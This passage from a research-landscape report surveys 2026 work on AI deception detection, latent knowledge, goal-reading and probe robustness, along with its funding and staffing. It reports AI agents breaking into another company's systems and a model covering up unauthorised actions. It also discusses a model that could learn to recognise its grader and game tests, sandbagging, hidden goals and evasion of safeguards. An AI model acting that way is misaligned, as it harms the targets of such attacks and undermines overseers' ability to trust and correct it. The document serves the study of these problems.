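Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had mainly followed a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. The team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It expects much of this research to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

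One reason is that reading what models write has become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the experiments with models that wrote out their reasoning, a judge that reads text was often the best lie detector, but this advantage could shrink if models write out less of their reasoning.

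Incidents give developers another reason to pay for this work. After a model attacks a real system or tries to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do, the developer has to explain to its staff and the public why it happened. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted. The team has contributed to Anthropic's reports on the summer's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in the company's evaluations and internal use.

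Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore wants to know what training changed inside the model before people use it in contexts where the training didn't carry over.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes some of this work. Researchers typically start with a transcript that worries them and use a sparse autoencoder to find which features were active in it. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

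Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before looking for features in them. In one example, a small model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 and wrongly answered 95. The usual method mostly found features for arithmetic and digits, while the averaged method found one for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the usual method.

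This saves investigators time, which makes it attractive to a developer with many transcripts to review. But it starts with behaviour that someone has already noticed. It could help a developer find more cases of a known problem, but would help much less with a model whose deception had left no suspicious transcript.

### Have safety failures created a market?

These events could mean that safety failures became expensive enough for developers to start paying for this work. When a model breaks into another company's systems, its developer can face legal claims and public criticism, and the developer's senior staff have less time for other work. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that OpenAI was also rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among its employees. Some of this follows from the economists' argument, because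 a developer can be the first to be harmed by its own model.

There is good evidence that demand has changed. OpenAI's leaders took part in the Goodfire talks, and a company doesn't discuss a purchase of that size for appearances. Anthropic has moved researchers off a long-running programme because it needs their help now. Monitoring for unspoken misalignment is close to deception detection, and tracing an unwanted action to its cause could reveal a goal or plan.

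The summer's incidents can't explain all of it, though. Google DeepMind had announced its new approach seven months before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders in its checks on Claude Opus 4.6. Developers were finding uses for interpretability as their models began to act more independently and behave differently in tests. The incidents probably made that work more urgent and easier to justify to executives.

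The other reading is that developers pay for help with current failures, control what outsiders can see, and leave long-term and worst-case questions to others. Goodfire's main task at OpenAI is to help researchers debug and monitor training. Anthropic's team mostly looks 6 to 18 months ahead. Transluce does not charge OpenAI for its time, and leaves findings about internal models out of its public report.

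Debugging and long-term safety work can overlap. Suppose OpenAI hired Goodfire to investigate a sudden rise in test scores during training, and Goodfire found that the model had learned to recognise the grader. OpenAI would treat this as a bug, but the finding could also show that the model behaves well only when someone is scoring it. A developer may therefore pay for evidence about worst-case risks even if it only wants to fix a bug.

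Demand that starts with an incident favours problems that leave visible evidence. The agents at OpenAI broke into another company, so investigators knew there was something to explain. A model that kept a lasting objective hidden would cause no incident, so nobody would urgently ask for the objective to be found. A developer might look anyway, but it would have to justify the cost by a possible problem rather than a recent failure.

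Control over access also limits the value of what developers buy. If OpenAI learns from Goodfire how to fix a fault but no one publishes the finding, other developers can't use it, even if OpenAI increases its budget.

The first reading therefore explains the new spending better, especially on deception and the causes of misbehaviour, though the second explains why that spending is limited. Developers now pay for help with failures they can observe, and sometimes for tools that might reveal hidden ones. Nothing in the Goodfire talks, the four agreements or the two teams' plans commits anyone to pay for a reporter that stays honest when no person can check its answers.

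## Who works on each problem now?

Developers' spending doesn't show how many people study belief, intent or the effect of training on a detector. Recent publications are better evidence, so a team counts as current here only if it published relevant work in 2025 or 2026. This excludes some well-known research, such as contrast-consistent search (2022), the quirky models (2023) and the maze study (2023).

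Two non-profits have newer plans for latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues posed the vault problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC now wants to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically, as Winer explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Transluce trains AI systems to answer questions about other AI systems. Its publications list, *Research*, includes August 2026 work on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters.

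| Problem | Team | Latest relevant work | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | ARC | Estimating rare failures, June 2026 | Donors | Active, new direction |
| Latent knowledge | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | In-house | Active |
| Latent knowledge | Transluce | Activation oracles, August 2026 | Donors | Active |
| Latent knowledge | Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues | Models that keep secrets, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
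| Goals and plans | Anthropic | Jacobian lens, July 2026 | In-house | Active |
| Goals and plans | FAR.AI | Sokoban network, 2025 | Philanthropy | May have stopped |
| Goals and plans | Cruz | Chess network, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Deception | UK AI Security Institute | Comparison of lie detectors, 2026 | UK government | Active |
| Deception | FAR.AI | Models that deny a hidden goal, 2026 | Philanthropy | Active |
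| Deception | Google DeepMind | Problems with evaluating detectors, 2025 | In-house | Active, new direction |
| Deception | Apollo Research | Deception probe, 2025 | Unclear | Now mostly tests behaviour |
| Deception | Several small groups | Tests of existing probes, 2026 | Unclear | Active |
| Robust detectors | FAR.AI | Adaptation to probes, 2026 | Philanthropy | Active |
| Robust detectors | Wong, with two Google DeepMind researchers | Reward hacking, 2026 | Partly in-house | Active |
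| Robust detectors | Wehner and Fritz | Toxicity probes, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Robust detectors | Goodfire | Probes as rewards, 2026 | Investors and customers | Active |

### Latent knowledge

Under ARC's current plan, researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure on a given range of inputs, and further training would then lower that probability. The plan doesn't involve training a reporter. Winer, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the main advantage over ordinary testing is that researchers wouldn't have to wait for a failure.

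Suppose a model fails on one input in 10 million, and its developer tests it on a million random inputs. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90

Suppose researchers know from a model's internals that it fails only when two conditions hold together, and that each holds on one input in 3,000. The model fails on about one input in 9 million if the conditions are independent, but on one in 3,000 if one always causes the other. Estimating the failure rate therefore requires understanding how the parts of the learned algorithm interact, as well as what they are.

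The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still a long way from applying its estimation method to a language model. It launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms for simple networks with random weights. The method would also leave part of the vault problem unsolved, because someone would have to define failure in terms the estimator can calculate. It is hard to define "the diamond is gone" that way when every camera still shows the diamond.

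ARC is putting more effort into its agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director promised to focus on the agenda for six months and expected the organisation to grow rapidly. Jacob Hilton stayed as vice president of research.

Anthropic has many more people on related work. The natural language autoencoder paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has 20 authors, all at Anthropic, though some may have spent only a few weeks on it. Since its change of priorities, the team has worked mainly on information that a model contains but does not output, and less directly on questions whose answers no person could check.

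Transluce has the broadest plan. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an oversight model on a large collection of experiments on the model under study. The oversight model would then be trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and finally fine-tuned to answer questions in plain language. It should also turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. For example, if someone asks when a model underperforms on purpose, the oversight model might return cases that a person could run.

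This is better than an answer alone, because a person can check the cases without trusting the oversight model. But it helps only with questions that such cases can settle. The training has the same limit as that of earlier activation oracles, because it uses tasks whose answers someone can verify.

Outside these organisations, the main recent evidence comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' work on secret-keeping models, which addresses a narrower problem than the vault.

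### Goals and plans

Anthropic published the only 2026 work in the roster on reading goals or plans inside a large language model. Its Jacobian lens and its investigations of unwanted actions could both lead researchers to a lasting objective, but only if the objective leaves a trace that someone thinks to investigate.

FAR.AI's Sokoban studies, the latest from 2025, give the best account of a plan inside a network. FAR.AI now describes its technical research as covering robustness, deception and red-teaming, and doesn't mention planning. The planning work may continue, but FAR.AI doesn't seem to be building a larger programme on it. Cruz's study of look-ahead in a chess network also dates from 2025.

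Two other organisations may contribute indirectly. Apollo Research may do so through its assessment at OpenAI, which relies mainly on behaviour, training records and written reasoning. Steinhardt plans for an oversight model to answer, among other questions, whether another model has an objective that it wouldn't disclose if asked. This is almost exactly the problem of finding a lasting objective, but so far it is only an aim.

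### Deception

More teams work on deception than on any other problem in the roster, partly because it takes relatively few resources to start. Apollo Research's method works on models with public weights, so a small group can train a probe, find a kind of lie it misses and publish the result without help from the model's developer. The teams of Natarajan and Jain, of von Klinski and Lapuschkin, and of Al Zami and Shanaz all did roughly this in 2026.

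The UK AI Security Institute has one of the larger public efforts. Nine people, including Jordan Taylor and Sid Black, signed its 2025 update on detecting sandbagging (listed under outputs in *Monitoring concepts*). Taylor and Black later ran the auditing game with Cedar and Oak. The institute's comparison of lie detectors followed in 2026.

FAR.AI works on both the detectors and what happens when developers train against them. It secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are among the main supporters. The money also pays for other research and for events, so the deception team's share could be much smaller.

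The Google DeepMind interpretability team's main recent contribution was to criticise how researchers label deception, which fits its new preference for problems where progress can be measured. Apollo Research has moved towards testing behaviour, and its recent work on deception has mainly been evaluating developers' models. Other researchers still usually use its probe as the baseline in their experiments.

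Two groups of grantees may add to this effort. Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals on deception closed only in May 2026, so the projects it funds have had little time to publish. The Alignment Project has chosen its first 60 grantees, and new partners brought the fund's total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund supports many kinds of alignment research, so the number of grants is a poor guide to how many people work on lie detectors.

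### Robust detectors

All four teams in the roster came to robustness through another subject. FAR.AI was studying deception, Wong and colleagues were studying reward hacking, Wehner and Fritz wanted less toxic replies, and Goodfire wanted fewer hallucinations. Several of these researchers therefore also appear in work on other problems, so adding robustness staff to deception staff would count some people twice.

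The cost of training may help explain why few small groups have followed them. A group can test a probe on a finished model just by running the model, but to study adaptation it has to train the model, often several times with different penalties, and repeat the runs to rule out chance. Developers can afford this, but their published work on probes in products mostly concerns users who try to get around a filter.

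ARC would eventually face this problem too, because its plan ends with training against the estimator. If the estimator missed some unsafe behavior, training could lower the estimate without making the model safer. ARC hopes to avoid this by basing the estimate on how the model works, but nobody has yet tested whether this prevents the problem in a large model.

### Resolution and Timaeus

Resolution, the largest new organisation in alignment research, does little on these four problems. It launched in 2026 as Sequent and brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit research group. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and its research directors will report to him. 80,000 Hours introduced him as Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist. Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in mathematics to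 become head of research at Timaeus, is also a founder. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Coefficient Giving calls its $160 million grant to Resolution its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The full amount is about five times what FAR.AI secured from all its supporters in 2025.

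Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in testing will also behave well where people can't control the situation. It named five research areas that could contribute:

- Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge the work of stronger ones.
- Learning theory, including Timaeus's work on how networks change during training.
- Heuristic arguments, the tradition to which ARC's estimators belong.
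- Game theory, including how several AI systems might behave together.
- Personas, or simple patterns that explain much of a model's behaviour.

Of Resolution's five areas, heuristic arguments is the closest to latent knowledge. Resolution says this area includes "mechanistic understanding of what models know" and estimating low-probability events. But it planned to start with only some of the five areas and let the directors it recruits determine the rest, so the description doesn't commit it to a latent knowledge programme. Its announcement doesn't mention deception detectors or probes.

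Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, which could be useful for finding a network's goals. The theory studies how a network's error varies with its weights, and relates the shape of the resulting error surface to what the network learns. Resolution hopes the theory will show when during training an intervention would have the most effect. The theory might also help researchers find out when a lasting objective formed, though Resolution hasn't presented that as an aim.

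The early output is more mathematical than that. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a Resolution researcher used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a result that the theory relies on. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in computing, and produced about 600,000 lines of code.

Resolution has also formed an agent foundations team, which works on theories of minds in general. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that its first projects concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. A better theory might eventually clarify what it means for a model to have a belief or a goal, which researchers studying deception need to know. Gillen doubts the work will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

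Redwood Research also received a large grant for neighbouring work. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which is best known for AI control. Control researchers look for ways to get useful work from a model even if it is trying to subvert its safeguards. A developer with good controls needs to know less about what the model believes or wants, so progress on control could make a weak lie detector less dangerous, though no more accurate.

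### Moves between sectors

Apollo Research's interpretability researchers joined Goodfire, where their work has to fit alongside contracts and products. Goodfire still publishes basic research, and anyone can build on the study of neurons by Tigges and colleagues, but that study is about language models in general, not deception. Non-profits seem to have lost influence over which questions these researchers pursue, more than access to their results.

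Developers recruited from the same small pool. Bilal Chughtai co-wrote Apollo's deception probe paper with three others in early 2025. By December Chughtai was at Google DeepMind and had joined Smith and others in setting out the team's pragmatic approach. Chughtai also co-wrote the criticism of deception benchmarks, so the move didn't end the public work, but it meant that another of the few people with direct experience of deception probes worked for a developer.

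Irving moved the other way, from Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute and then to Resolution, a non-profit. This gives Resolution experience from companies and government, but the institute has lost staff. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau left with Irving, and more colleagues planned to follow. Both were on the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. Taylor and Black, whose work is closer to deception detection, are not among Resolution's named founders, so the institute's work on detectors may be less affected.

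The merger with Timaeus moved people from one non-profit to another, which doesn't in itself enlarge the field, but it should give them more computing power, more engineers and better pay. Resolution pays well above non-profit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that developers offer. It has acknowledged that its hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to recruit beginners who need a lot of mentoring. A small team studying deception that lost a senior member to Resolution would have trouble replacing that person, even if it had the money.

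### How many people are there?

No organisation publishes a headcount for these problems. The best baseline is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which sorts the field into research agendas and estimates how many full-time-equivalent workers each had. Arb Research produced the review with funding from Coefficient Giving.

| Agenda in the review | Nearest problem | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
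|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring concepts | Deception, goals | 50–100 | 11 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Deception | 10–50 | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Model values and preferences | Goals, studied through behaviour | 30 | 14 |
| Heuristic explanations | Latent knowledge, by ARC's approach | 1–10 | 5 |

None of the review's agendas is specifically about keeping probes reliable under training pressure, and none is about goals inside a model. The agenda closest to goals studies preferences, mostly by asking models to make choices.

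The estimates are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and its reviewers said they were not specialists in most of the field. They also expected to capture mainly work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. The estimates therefore probably undercount work on the worst-case version of latent knowledge, since someone could think about it for a year without producing a paper.

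Unpublished work inside companies is a bigger gap in the estimate. The review lists interpretability among OpenAI's safety teams but found no public alignment agenda for the company. The estimate would be the same whether OpenAI had two people or twenty studying deception in its models' activations.

The categories also overlap. Apollo's deception probe is listed under *Monitoring concepts*, which also covers refusal, persuasion and misuse. Some of the 50 to 100 people in that category therefore belong with the deception researchers, but many don't. Steinhardt appears under at least five agendas, including latent knowledge and AI systems that explain other AI systems, so adding up the names under each agenda would count the same person at least five times.

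The figures also predate most of the changes of 2026. If Resolution reaches 40 staff, it will be at least as large as the whole latent knowledge agenda was in 2025, but its staff might do almost no work on any of the four problems. Anthropic's change of priorities, by contrast, moves existing researchers closer to working on deception and the causes of misbehaviour without adding anyone to the field.

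From most to least staffed, the likely order is:

1. **Deception detection.** It has the most separate teams, with current work in government, non-profits, companies and small research groups. The review's range for lie detectors starts lower than its range for latent knowledge, but it leaves out the deception work under monitoring concepts. Confidence in first place is fairly high.
2. **Latent knowledge.** ARC, Anthropic and Transluce all have active programmes. Confidence is moderate, and it depends on counting methods that read what a model knows in cases people can check. Far fewer people work on the vault problem itself, perhaps no more than ARC's own staff and a few others.
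3. **Goals and plans.** Anthropic's team accounts for most of the visible work on large models. Confidence is low, because the same researchers also study knowledge and deception, and because third place requires counting plans for the next few steps.
4. **Robust detectors.** No team in the roster appears to work on this full-time. Confidence is low here too: developers may be running unpublished tests on their own models, and if only searches for lasting objectives counted as work on goals, goals would probably come last instead.
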